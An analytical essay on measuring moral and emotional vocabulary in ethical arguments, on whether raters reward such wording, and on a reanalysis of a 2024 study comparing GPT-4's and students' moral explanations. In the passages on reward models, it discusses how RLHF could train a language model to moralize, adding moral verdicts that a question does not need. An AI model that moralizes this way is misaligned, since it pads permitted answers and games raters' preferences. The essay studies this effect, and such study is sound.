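# Moralized vocabulary and the judged quality of ethical reasoning

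## Moral words, quality ratings and reward models

The wording of an ethical argument may sway people who are judging its reasoning. Suppose a tenant asks two advisers whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for damage that the tenant did not cause. The first says no, because the lease allows deductions only for damage by the tenant. The second gives the same answer and reason, but adds that keeping the money would be wrong, cruel and heartless. If a group of raters then marks the second answer as better reasoned, the extra moral words are probably why.

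Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgments of which answer is better. If raters prefer answers simply because they contain moral words, training could teach a model to moralize, which means adding moral evaluation that neither the question nor the argument needs. There is little direct evidence for this whole sequence, and testing it first requires a way to measure how moralized a text's wording is.

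Two kinds of word are at issue. Moralized vocabulary evaluates in moral terms: "wrong", "duty", "violation", "dignity". Affect-laden words express or evoke emotion: "cruel", "heartless", "compassion". The kinds overlap, since "cruel" both condemns and stirs feeling, but they can also come apart. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how*, scored persuasive arguments with one word list for morality and another for sentiment, and found that a language model's arguments held more moral language than people's but did not differ in sentiment. (The sentiment score adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so a text full of both praise and horror can come out neutral. It is a weak test of how emotional a text is.)

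Moral density is the number of moral and emotionally charged words per 100 words of text, counted with a word list. Researchers have to state which list they used because two reasonable lists can rank the same pair of texts in opposite orders.

### How the counting tools work

Psychologists often do this kind of counting with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC. Hunter and Grant explain in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that the program assigns each word or short phrase to one or more categories, then reports the percentage of the text in each category. If 3 words out of 60 belong to a category, the text scores 5 percent, which is a density of 5 per 100 words.

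LIWC can also run on word lists written by others. The best-known moral list is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which is based on a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns under the five headings of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each heading has a set of virtue words and a set of vice words. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* reports that the first version had 156 words and 168 word stems (a stem matches every word that begins with it). According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, version 2.0 has about 210 words per category, up from about 32 in the first. The paper gives "compassion" and "brutality" as examples from care, and "duty" and "overthrowing" as examples from authority.

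To check the larger list, its makers recruited more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to write essays of about 100 words, each on one of the ten virtue and vice categories. They then compared the density of words from the matching category in each essay with the density of words from the other categories. *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, the page where the software company Provalis Research distributes the list, reports that the new categories had higher average validity than the old ones. This is decent evidence that the list can be used to identify the topic of an essay written about, say, betrayal. It is much weaker evidence that the list can be used to distinguish a plainly worded argument from a preachy one on the same topic, which is what a test for moralizing needs.

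Version 2.0 is a fixed list without weights, so "murder" counts as much as a milder word in the same category. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) uses probabilities instead. Its developers randomly assigned one moral foundation to each of several hundred people and asked them to highlight passages in news articles that expressed it. A word's score for a foundation is the share of its appearances that readers assigned to that foundation highlighted. If readers looking for care and harm saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care score would be 0.8. The finished dictionary has 3,270 words, each with five scores, one per foundation.

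As a side effect, the change brought ordinary words into the dictionary. People highlighted whole stretches of text, so words that happened to stand near moral ones were included too, with low probabilities. That does little harm as long as the probabilities stay attached. But the GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added to GCAM*, a notice about a large database of news coverage, offers a simpler measure, which is the number of words in an article that appear anywhere in the eMFD, divided by the article's length. This is what moral density means here, and it turns the eMFD back into a fixed list, and a very broad one. The eMFD's own scoring software instead averages the scores of the words it matched, so a long text with two strongly moral words can outscore a text with forty mild ones. Two researchers who both report that they "used the eMFD" may therefore have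 measured different things.

Researchers can also choose from other lists, such as the *Enhanced Morality Lexicon*, which contains 4,636 words. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, by Malik, Youk and colleagues, includes different words because it is based on a different theory, in which morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation.

### Counting the robbery passages

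A published pair of passages shows how much depends on the list. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked US adults to compare two short explanations of why an act is or is not wrong, one by an undergraduate and one by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, without revealing the sources. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher overall. In one of the ten scenarios, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint.

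The student's passage has 46 words and GPT-4's has 58, counting "hard-working" as one word. A narrow list of moral words includes only those that state a moral verdict or claim outright: "wrong", "innocent", "violation" and "right" in the sense of an entitlement. The student uses "wrong" twice and "innocent" once, while GPT-4 uses "wrong", "violation" and "right" once each. Each passage therefore has three moral words, which is 6.5 per 100 words for the student and 5.2 for GPT-4.

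A broad list adds words for harm, force and theft, and for the goods that such acts threaten. With this list, the count for the student's passage also includes "hurt" and "robbed", while the count for GPT-4's also includes "force", "intimidation", "threaten", "safety", "autonomy", "stolen" and "harm". This reverses the order, making GPT-4's passage nearly 60 percent denser in moral words than the student's.

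| Word list | Student's passage (46 words) | GPT-4's passage (58 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, without "innocent" | 2 words, 4.3 per 100 | 3 words, 5.2 per 100 |
| Narrow | 3 words, 6.5 per 100 | 3 words, 5.2 per 100 |
| Broad | 5 words, 10.9 per 100 | 10 words, 17.2 per 100 |

These are hand counts using word lists made up for the example, and a published dictionary would give different figures. Still, the first two rows differ by only one word, "innocent", and that word decides which passage is more moralized. In a text this short, each word adds about two points of density, so nearly any borderline decision can matter. The broad result is more robust. Adding "hard-working", "negative" and "addiction" (which both writers use) to the list raises the figures to 15.2 and 20.7 but doesn't change their order.

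The broad list agrees with the idea that raters prefer the denser text, but preferring the list for that reason would mean choosing a measure by its result. The broad list also partly measures the subject of the text. "Robbed" and "stolen" describe what happened, and anyone who explains why a robbery is wrong will probably need a word of that kind, however dry the explanation. The narrow list avoids this problem but misses "intimidation" and "threaten", which surely add to the force of GPT-4's passage.

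The same problem occurs in research with far more text. Scholars have tried for years to determine whether liberals or conservatives use more moral language, and Wang and Inbar describe the findings as inconsistent and dependent on the dictionary used. They point out that word counting becomes unreliable when the listed words are rare, because the result then depends heavily on which words the list includes.

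### What a count gets wrong

Even a well-chosen list makes mistakes, because it matches words without regard to the sentence around them.

Negation is the most familiar case. In another scenario, a man wears a skirt to the office. A writer who says this is "not wrong" gets the same point for "wrong" as a writer who condemns him. That may be acceptable for measuring moral density, since both writers use moral terms, but it is an error if the count is meant to measure how much a text condemns. The count also misleads when someone writes that a question "is not about duty" to keep morality out of it.

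Double meanings distort density itself more. "Right" can mean correct or the opposite of left, and "good" in "a good deal of money" means large. In the robbery passages, the student writes that the man robbed someone "just to feed his addiction", where "just" means "only". A program that lists "just" as a fairness word would count it, and the student's density under the narrow list would rise from 6.5 to 8.7.

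Word lists also miss moral claims made without moral words. The student's second sentence, which argues that the victim suffered a serious effect even if the robber never fired, is arguably the best reason in the passage, but it contains no word from either list. A writer can also moralize by tone or by a pointed question and score zero. A partial remedy is to count words by their meaning as well as by exact match. *Vec-tionaries for Extracting Latent Message Features* (2023) combines a dictionary with word embeddings, which represent words as points in a mathematical space where related words lie close together, so words missing from the list can still contribute to the score.

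Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, compared dictionary scores with human ratings of sentiment and emotion in 213 news headlines. The dictionary scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.22 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, even with a correction for negation that reversed any emotional word within three words of a "not". Three versions of OpenAI's GPT, prompted in ordinary language, reached 0.56 to 0.77. Headlines are about the hardest case for a dictionary because many will contain no listed word, so dictionaries should do somewhat better on longer answers.

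That result may justify replacing word lists with a language model for measuring emotion, but the same study is less encouraging about morality. On 16,123 Reddit comments, GPT-4 scored 0.53 at detecting talk of care and 0.19 at detecting talk of purity, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. Newer models may do better, but *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) warns against treating language models as a universal solution for text analysis, partly because outsiders cannot see how they arrive at an answer. A language model is also an awkward tool for counting moral words when the question is whether language models favor them. Word lists are crude, but anyone can check which words produced the number.

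### From ratings to a trained model

A rating is a rater's judgment of an answer's quality, given as a score or as a choice between answers. This judgment may not match the quality of the answer's reasoning.

Developers collect ratings because they cannot write down a rule for what makes one answer better than another, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A rater reads a question with two answers and picks one, and the question, answers and choice together form a preference pair. Scores can also be turned into pairs by treating the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. Participants in the Moral Turing Test produced similar records each time they chose between Response A and Response B, although that study was not about training.

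The developer uses a large collection of such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until, in most pairs, it gives the higher number to the answer people preferred. Developers build reward models to score answers that no person has read.

A preference pair normally doesn't record why the rater chose one answer over the other. The two answers about the deposit differ only by a few moral words, so if raters preferred the second, a reward model can fit that choice only by giving those words, or something about them, a higher score. Real pairs usually differ in length, accuracy, tone and structure all at once, and the answer with more moral words may also have the better reasons. Aharoni and colleagues similarly note that style and content could be hard to separate in their own passages,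 because readers use word choice to infer what a message means and how good it is. A reward model has the same problem and less information to resolve it, since it has only the texts and the raters' choices.

In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Repeated many times, this process is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If moral words raise the score, the language model should gradually use more of them, perhaps even on questions with little moral content. This can happen without anyone wanting a moralizing model. The raters may not even notice that they favor moral words, because a preference too slight to see in any one choice can still form a pattern across many thousands of pairs.

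Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often instruct a language model, called a model judge, to grade or compare answers instead. They can use its judgments in preference pairs, as they use human ones, or as test scores for finished models. A model judge has usually been trained with RLHF or a similar method, so a bias toward moral words that began with human raters could carry over into the judgments used to train the next model.

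## When a moral word is part of the argument and when it is only a cue

A rater who prefers the answer with more moral words isn't necessarily biased. When the tenant's second adviser calls it "cruel" to keep the deposit, he may be describing something about the landlord's conduct that the first adviser left out, and his answer may then deserve the higher mark. But if the word adds no information, the higher mark is a mistake. A test for bias needs a definition that distinguishes these two cases.

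### The claim as a difference between two ratings

The claim is that raters give an argument higher marks when its moral density goes up while its reasons, inference, verdict and length stay the same. The reasons are the considerations that the writer offers, the inference is the route from them to the conclusion, and the verdict is the conclusion itself, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". The size of the effect is

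Δ = E[Y | do(M = m₁, C = c)] − E[Y | do(M = m₀, C = c)]

Y is the rating. E is the expected value, here the average over all raters who might read the text. M is moral density, and m₁ is a higher density than m₀. C is everything held fixed (reasons, inference, verdict and length), and c is what those are in the argument under test. The "do", from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone writes the text to have these values instead of finding existing texts that already have them. The claim is true if Δ is greater than zero.

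Suppose 200 people rate an answer about the deposit from 1 to 10, and each is randomly assigned to read either a plain or a moralized version. If the plain version averages 6.1 and the moralized one 6.6, the estimate of Δ is 0.5. If raters instead see both versions and choose one, Y is 1 for the text they choose and 0 for the other. A Δ of zero then means raters choose each version half the time, and a Δ of 0.2 means they choose the moralized version 60 percent of the time.

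The "do" is needed because existing texts usually differ in more than their wording. For example, only GPT-4's robbery passage mentioned autonomy, so a preference for it could be a preference for its reasons. Estimating Δ requires matched rewrites of one argument that keep the same reasons, conclusion and length but differ in moral density. If Δ is positive, moral wording is a surface cue that changes the rating without changing how good the argument is.

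A test meant to isolate one property of a text can easily vary others too. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied how 14 language models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". This prompt concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", so a component of the model that responds to it could be responding to any of the three. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one respect at a time, and five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. The models then received every pair both with and without "morally". Some internal features that had looked moral, because they separated moral prompts from neutral ones, responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about. The experiment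 did not involve ratings of arguments, but a comparison of moralized answers with plain ones can go wrong in the same way if the answers differ in more than their wording.

### What "no better" could mean

Argument quality is the degree to which an argument's reasons are true, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion, regardless of wording. People who grade arguments may use narrower or broader standards.

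Logicians call an argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. "It was wrong, so it was wrong" is sound whenever the act was wrong, but it gives no reason for thinking so. A good argument also needs reasons that are relevant to the question and strong enough to settle it. The landlord may be rich, but that has little to do with who should pay for the damage. A lease that limits deductions to damage by the tenant is directly relevant.

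An argument can meet these standards for one person's interests and still ignore someone else's. A case for closing a playground might give good evidence about the neighbors' sleep and never mention the children. It is therefore worth checking separately whether an argument considers everyone affected, especially in ethics, where leaving someone out may be its main flaw.

Another option is to define quality as fit with a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into an overall judgment, and noticing what further information is needed. This is a good working definition, partly because none of the five tasks mentions wording. But they had people compare answers on each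 task, so they were still measuring judged quality, with five judgments instead of one. They acknowledge that differences in style between human and model answers may have influenced the assessors.

If a rubric awards points for strong ethical language, extra moral words improve the answer by definition. A higher score for those words is then not evidence of bias, even if whoever wrote the rubric didn't intend that result.

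Matched rewrites make it less urgent to choose among these standards. If two versions have the same reasons, inference and verdict, they are equally good on any standard that ignores wording.

Agreement with the verdict is different from all of these, although researchers often measure it instead. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 75 percent compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while 39 percent assessed the quality of the reasoning. Kilov and colleagues use mathematics to explain the problem with relying on verdicts. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. In ethics, reasonable people also disagree, so two answers with opposite verdicts can be equally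 well argued. A rater may also give an answer a better mark just because they share its verdict. That would be a separate bias, so the verdict belongs in C.

Even studies that check the reasoning may not measure argument quality. Snoswell and colleagues report that nearly all the papers that checked it relied on human assessment, often on subjective judgments of quality. They want justifications to be more than "appealing verbiage" that resembles what a person might say, and they say a valid argument should pick out the relevant features and connect them to reasons that lead to a sensible conclusion. If moral wording affects raters, the effect would be hardest to notice in subjective scores for reasoning.

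### Words that carry content

All of this assumes that a writer can change the moral wording of an argument without changing its content. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is possible.

C. L. Stevenson (1937), in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, gave an influential reason to think that a moral word is sometimes only a cue. He defined a word's emotive meaning as its tendency, acquired through the history of its use, to produce feelings in people. In his example, a man calls a woman an "old maid" when he could have said "elderly spinster". Both phrases can convey the same fact about her, and Stevenson held that they differ only in emotive meaning. If moral words are like this, a writer can swap one for another and change only what readers feel.

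Stevenson also thought that no two words have quite the same emotive meaning, so a plain version of an argument can be milder than a moralized one but is probably not neutral. He thought people use ethical statements mainly to influence attitudes, and only secondarily to report facts. On that view, "wrong" is itself partly an attempt at influence, and removing all the emotive meaning from an ethical argument would also remove its conclusion. An experiment can therefore compare ethical arguments that have more or less moral wording, but it can't include one that has none.

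Content can also change while the word stays the same. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from the French national research center (CNRS), recounts another of Stevenson's examples. One speaker says a friend lacks culture, citing gaps in the friend's education and literary references. The other replies that the friend has deeper culture than most people, citing imagination and originality. Both speakers use "culture" as praise, but for different qualities. Two arguments can therefore have the same moral density, and even use the same moral words, but give different reasons.

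"Cruel" is harder to handle than "wrong" because it describes an act as well as evaluating it. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts that do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thin ones, such as right, bad and permissible, which evaluate with little or no description. Calling an act selfish, for example, normally evaluates it as bad in some way, but it also describes the person as putting their own interests ahead of other people's. This descriptive part lets a thick word serve as a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives an example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, in which someone decides not to tell a lie because it would be dishonest. An editor who deletes "dishonest" as moralizing also deletes the person's reason.

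Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation in a word like "cruel" can be separated from its description. Separabilists, such as R. M. Hare, hold that the two are distinct components that can be separated at least in principle, while inseparabilists, including Williams, hold that they are fused.

The inseparabilists often rely on an argument by John McDowell. If some neutral description fit exactly the acts that people call "lewd", someone with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description and apply "lewd" correctly to new cases. McDowell thought that such a person could not, because the cases look alike only to someone who can at least imagine the outlook of those who use the word. If he is right, no such description exists.

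Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who are separabilists, reply that the evaluative and descriptive components can still be distinct. On their account, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good and that certain features it has as a distribution make it good, without specifying which features. Nobody can apply the word correctly without a view about which features those are, so the outsider fails to apply it correctly, as McDowell predicted. But the word's meaning still consists of an evaluation and a partial description.

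This debate makes little difference to someone rewriting an argument. If the inseparabilists are right, any neutral replacement for "cruel" changes the content. If Elstein and Hurka are right, the word's descriptive and evaluative components are separate, but the word leaves part of the description open, so a writer who spells it out will probably add or lose something.

In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) tested how ordinary speakers understand thick words. They asked 779 native English speakers to rate whether a speaker contradicts herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). When the speaker called someone's behavior rude or cruel and then denied saying anything negative about it, the ratings averaged 7.29. The average was almost the same, 7.33, when she denied something that her words strictly entail, for instance by calling an object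 a couch and denying that it was furniture. Sentences with positive words such as "honest" averaged 5.98. When the speaker denied something she had only hinted at, the averages were around 3.

Most people seem to treat the condemnation in "cruel" as almost part of the word's meaning, so a writer who replaces the word with a neutral description removes a claim as well as a feeling. The results do not settle whether the word's descriptive content and its condemnation can be separated, because someone who thinks they can't be would expect much the same ratings.

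The safest words to vary in a test are therefore thin words that repeat a verdict already in the text and words that intensify that verdict. Thick words should count as content unless there is good reason not to count them. Annotators can be asked to make this distinction. The guidelines for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), a collection of Reddit comments with moral labels, have a separate label for thin moral language.

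### Three rewrites of one argument

Suppose someone asks whether Tom acted wrongly, and gets this answer:

> Tom took the lamp off the bicycle that Ana rides to work. He did not ask her, and she had to ride home in the dark. What he did was wrong.

The table shows three ways to moralize it, with densities under the narrow and broad word lists from the robbery example. Only the broad list counts words such as "stole" and "safety".

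| Version | Words | Narrow density | Broad density | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31 | 3.2 | 3.2 | |
| "wrong, deeply and profoundly wrong" | 35 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Emphasis |
| "stole" in place of "took" | 31 | 3.2 | 6.5 | A claim about ownership |
| "wrong, because it violated her right to safety" | 38 | 7.9 | 10.5 | A premise about rights |

"Deeply and profoundly wrong" is almost purely a cue, because it repeats the verdict without giving any further reason for it. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen suggest that "truly" and "really" often highlight the evaluative side of the adjectives they modify. "Deeply" and "profoundly" plausibly do the same.

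The phrase is a pure cue only when the question is whether Tom acted wrongly. Because it also expresses a degree, it would change the verdict on how serious his act was, and for a bicycle lamp it would probably be an exaggeration that a careful rater should mark down.

"Stole" adds information, although it looks like the cleanest of the three edits because it changes only one word and keeps the length the same. The plain version leaves open whose lamp it was. It might have been Tom's, lent to Ana for the winter. "Stole" implies that the lamp belonged to someone else and that Tom had no right to take it. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded language from their second set of scenarios because, they note, verbs like "steal" immediately flag what is morally at stake. How much the word adds depends on what the rater already knows. If the question states that Tom took Ana's own lamp and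 meant to keep it, "stole" mostly sums up known facts and is closer to being a cue.

The phrase about rights adds the premise that Ana has a right to safety and that Tom violated it. In the plain version, the reader has to work out why it matters that she rode home in the dark. The premise supplies a reason, and if it is true, it improves the argument.

One way to check an edit is to ask whether someone who accepts every sentence of the plain version could still dispute the new words. They could say that the lamp was Tom's, so he didn't steal it, or that he was merely inconsiderate and didn't violate a right. They could dispute only the degree expressed by "deeply and profoundly."

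New content does not always improve an argument. If the lamp was Tom's, saying he "stole" it adds a false claim and makes the argument worse. A rater who marks the argument higher has mistakenly accepted that claim, which is a different error from being swayed by wording that adds no new claim.

Word counts don't help tell these edits apart. The version with the premise about rights has the highest density on both lists, and the version with "stole" has either the same density as the plain version or twice as much, depending on the list.

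### Length and added premises

A confounder is a third factor that affects both things a researcher is comparing, and so creates or distorts a link between them. Length is the obvious one here. Adding "deeply and profoundly wrong" makes a text longer as well as more moralized, and some raters may take a longer answer for a more thorough one. Among unedited answers, the longer ones may also have more moral comment, because their writers kept writing after they had answered the question.

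To separate the effect of moral wording from that of length, the plain version can be made as long as the emphatic one. Beginning its last sentence with "To answer the question, what he did was wrong" brings it to 35 words, the same as the emphatic version, without adding moral words. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original plain version averages 5.0 out of 10, the lengthened plain version 5.2 and the emphatic version 5.6. Comparing the emphatic version with the original plain one would put the effect of the moral wording at 0.6, but 0.2 of that comes from length, so 0.4 is the better estimate.

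The words "violated her right to safety" add a premise that improves the argument, and raters score the better argument higher. The premise is a mediator, meaning a step between the cause (the wording) and the effect (the rating). Raters who respond to it are judging as they should. A researcher who attributed the whole increase to a bias toward moral words would count some good judgment as bias.

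A developer can also go wrong by adjusting scores for the premise as if it were length. Suppose the version with the premise averages 6.4. The emphatic wording added 0.4 points while raising narrow density by about 2.9, so the developer deducts 0.14 points per unit of density from every answer. The version with the premise then loses about 0.65 points more than the original plain version, nearly half of its 1.4-point lead. Part of that loss may be fair, since "violated" and "right" could also work as cues. But the deduction would be the same even if the premise were the best reason in the answer. A fairer comparison keeps the premise in both versions and varies only the words around it.

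Scoring parts of the reasoning separately can cause the opposite error. A researcher might ask raters to score the reasons separately, then look for an effect of moral wording among answers whose reasons scored equally. But moral words may well raise those scores too, in which case the adjustment would hide the bias the researcher was looking for. The researcher needs to establish that the reasons are the same without relying on scores that the wording could have influenced.

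### Whether moral seriousness is a virtue

Some people will object that moral language can contribute to ethical reasoning even when it adds no premise. Someone who describes torture in the tone of a parking dispute seems to have missed how much is at stake, and a sense of the stakes is arguably part of good ethical reasoning. A rater who rewards strong words may be responding to evidence that the writer has that sense. Stevenson offers some support for this view. He wrote that when people disagree because one is sympathetic and the other is cold, a moving description of the sufferings of the poor may be the only way to bring them to agreement, and he saw no reason to scorn it.

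The objection is correct that seriousness matters, but most of what makes an argument serious should already be in its reasons. A serious writer notices who gets hurt and how badly, considers what the accused could say in defense, and doesn't exaggerate a small loss such as a missing lamp. Matched rewrites keep all of that the same and change only the moralized wording, which anyone can add without having thought about the case. That wording is weak evidence of care when the writer may be a language model that training has rewarded for sounding caring.

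Stevenson also called moving appeals persuasive rather than rational, though such an appeal can be valuable without being good reasoning. He thought reasons do much more to resolve disagreement than the persuasive force of an ethical judgment does.

The objection is stronger when raters are judging something other than reasoning. If Ana had been knocked off her bicycle in the dark and asked for advice, a flat, accurate answer might well be worse advice than a warm one with the same content. Raters would then be right to prefer the warm answer if they were asked which would help her more, but wrong to prefer it if they were asked which was better reasoned.

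## The Moral Turing Test of 2024 and the reanalysis that credits style

The two robbery passages come from an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues that compared answers students and GPT-4 wrote independently, not matched rewrites. A reply published in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, in November 2025 attributes people's preference for GPT-4's answers to style. If style here includes moral words, this exchange is some of the most direct evidence that such words raise judged quality. But the experiment had only ten pairs of passages, too few to show which feature of the wording mattered, or whether the wording mattered at all.

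### How the passages were made

The design comes from a 2000 proposal by Allen, Varner and Zinser. In an ordinary Turing test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues suggested a version about right and wrong, but noticed that a machine could fail it by giving answers that were recognizably better than a person's. They therefore added a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are morally better and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. Aharoni and colleagues ran modified forms of both, and the comparative one produced the quality ratings.

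The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts is or is not wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as the armed robbery and shooting a dog. The other five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Two trained raters picked the best student answer for each act. They checked that it had at least 150 characters, explained its verdict and gave at least one moral reason. They also considered how much they agreed with it and how good they thought it was.

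The researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answer to each. In this respect the comparison favored the students, because GPT-4's first attempt was compared with the best of 68 student answers. Selecting the best answers may also have raised the moral density of the student passages, since answers that gave a moral reason were more likely to be chosen.

GPT-4's answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. Its final answers averaged 405 characters (ranging from 331 to 467) and the students' averaged 324 (192 to 560). The researchers kept this 25 percent difference to preserve GPT-4's natural way of writing, but varied the line spacing to make it less visible. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which had opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

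Those edits probably removed some real influences on the ratings. In *A moral Turing test*, a similar experiment, features including typos, first-person pronouns and length affected whether people agreed with a moral justification. Aharoni and colleagues dealt with the first two, at least in part, but only reduced the third.

The participants were US adults, recruited online to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 who agreed to take part, 299 finished the survey and 286 passed the attention checks. The paper's abstract gives the sample as 299, but the results are for the 286. Participants saw the two passages in each pair side by side and answered ten questions by choosing Response A, Response B or "no preference". When the researchers asked afterwards who might have written the passages, only seven people guessed that a machine had written any of them, so opinions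 about AI can hardly explain the ratings.

### What people preferred

For each question, participants lost a point each time they chose GPT-4's passage and gained one each time they chose the student's. Over ten pairs, the score could range from −10 (always GPT-4) to +10 (always the student). The researchers averaged each participant's scores on the ten questions, and the median of these averages was −1.40.

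A score of −1.40 indicates a modest preference for GPT-4's passages. Someone with that score who never answered "no preference" would have chosen GPT-4's passage over the student's about 57% of the time. The paper reports a large effect size (r = −0.64), but that statistic mainly reflects how consistently participants leaned toward GPT-4, so even a slight preference can produce a large r if nearly everyone shares it.

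| Question | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −2.96 | −3 |
| Rational | −2.40 | −2 |
| Agreement | −2.10 | −2 |
| Trustworthy | −1.54 | −1 |
| Virtuous | −1.17 | −1 |
| Fair | −1.12 | −1 |
| Better person | −1.08 | −1 |
| Emotional (reversed) | −0.34 | 0 |
| Biased (reversed) | −0.21 | 0 |
| Compassionate | 0.01 | 0 |

(The paper prints the mean for "biased" as −21, which is outside the scale, so it evidently should be −0.21.) After a correction for asking ten questions at once, only the first seven of the ten differences were statistically reliable.

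The gap for "intelligent" is more than twice the gap for "virtuous". This is a little surprising if moral words explain the preference, because one would expect a passage full of "violation" and "right" to make its writer seem virtuous or good more than clever. Formal vocabulary, greater length or better reasons would each explain the difference more naturally. The difference is only weak evidence against the moral-words explanation, because participants who favored a passage on one question tended to favor it on the others, so an impression that began with moral words could have spread to the other questions. GPT-4 also had a clear lead on "rational", the question closest to whether an argument is well reasoned.

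Another comparison seems to give more support to the idea that moral vocabulary influenced the raters. The preference for GPT-4 was stronger for the five moral transgressions than for the five conventional ones. The paper reports the medians as −90 and −40 on a scale from −5 to +5, evidently misprints for −0.90 and −0.40. A writer has more reason to use moral language about a robbery than about bad table manners, so if raters like such language, GPT-4's advantage should be larger for moral transgressions.

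But other explanations predict the same thing. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts in a more impartial and nuanced way, which would be an advantage in reasoning. Participants may also have preferred GPT-4's passages partly for their verdicts. People disagree about whether it is wrong for a man to wear a skirt to the office, and a participant who sees nothing wrong with it will presumably prefer a passage that says so. The researchers did not require the two passages in a pair to reach the same verdict, and "agreement" had one of the largest gaps.

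### Why the "emotional" result is awkward

The claim about raters covers affect-laden words as well as moral ones, but this study gives little support to the part about affect. Participants judged which response was more emotional, and on average they saw no reliable difference. The researchers treated being emotional as a fault and reversed the score, so the mean of −0.34 indicates that GPT-4's passages seemed slightly *less* emotional than the students'.

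With 286 participants and the spread of scores that the paper reports, the margin of error on that mean is also about 0.34. The students' passages could therefore have seemed more emotional by anywhere from zero to about 0.7 pairs in ten. GPT-4's passages are unlikely to have seemed noticeably more emotional. The result for "compassionate" is similarly precise and almost exactly zero, so a lack of data doesn't explain why the study didn't find GPT-4's passages more emotional or more compassionate.

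If GPT-4 had won by moving its readers with words such as "cruel" and "heartless", its passages should have seemed more emotional. There are two ways to defend the explanation, though neither has much support. The first is that a text can contain many emotional words without seeming emotional. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* used LIWC to count words in news articles, and found that ChatGPT's factual articles contained nearly twice as much emotional language as people's but less than half as much informal language. The clear increase was in positive words. GPT-4's moral passages might likewise combine emotional words with a formal tone that makes them less noticeable, but news articles are poor evidence about the wording of ten short explanations of wrongdoing.

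The second possibility is that the average hides differences between pairs. GPT-4's passage might have seemed more emotional than the student's for the robbery and less emotional for the funeral, so the differences canceled out. Scores for each pair would show whether this happened. If affect-laden words matter, GPT-4's lead should be largest in the pairs where its passage seemed more emotional.

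Moralized vocabulary without much emotion fits the results better. "Violation", "right" and "autonomy" are moral terms with a rather legal tone, and a passage that relies on them could easily seem both principled and rational. GPT-4 scored highly on intelligence and rationality but not on emotion or compassion, which Aharoni and colleagues compare to a description of psychopaths as people who "know the words but not the music". Their experiment may therefore be informative about moral words, but it offers very little support for an effect of emotional ones.

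### The reply

The reply's title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), is a causal claim. The abstract restates the design and main results of the 2024 experiment but does not specify the stylistic features, how they were measured or how much of the preference they explain. "Stylistic language" could mean moral words, but it could equally mean formal words, complex sentences or length, in which case the reply would offer a rival to the moral-words explanation. Aharoni and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer.

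The two sides may disagree less than the title suggests. The 2024 paper is about what participants perceived. It describes GPT-4's answers as "perceived as superior" and warns that people may accept bad moral advice from a model that uses moral language convincingly without understanding it. All of that is compatible with the view that style produced the perception. The dispute is about whether GPT-4's passages were also better argued. The paper is less clear on that, since it refers to the model's "very sophistication" as well as to how sophisticated people found it.

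Crediting style requires showing that the reasons did not produce the preference, which is hard, as the robbery pair illustrates. The student begins by saying that the man "hurt" his victim, although the scenario mentions no injury. GPT-4 says that he used force and intimidation to threaten the passerby's life, which is an accurate description of holding someone at gunpoint, and then says which rights this violated. Both also assume that the man got the money, which is not in the scenario. A careful reader could prefer GPT-4's passage because it describes the wrong more accurately, even if it were written as dryly as possible.

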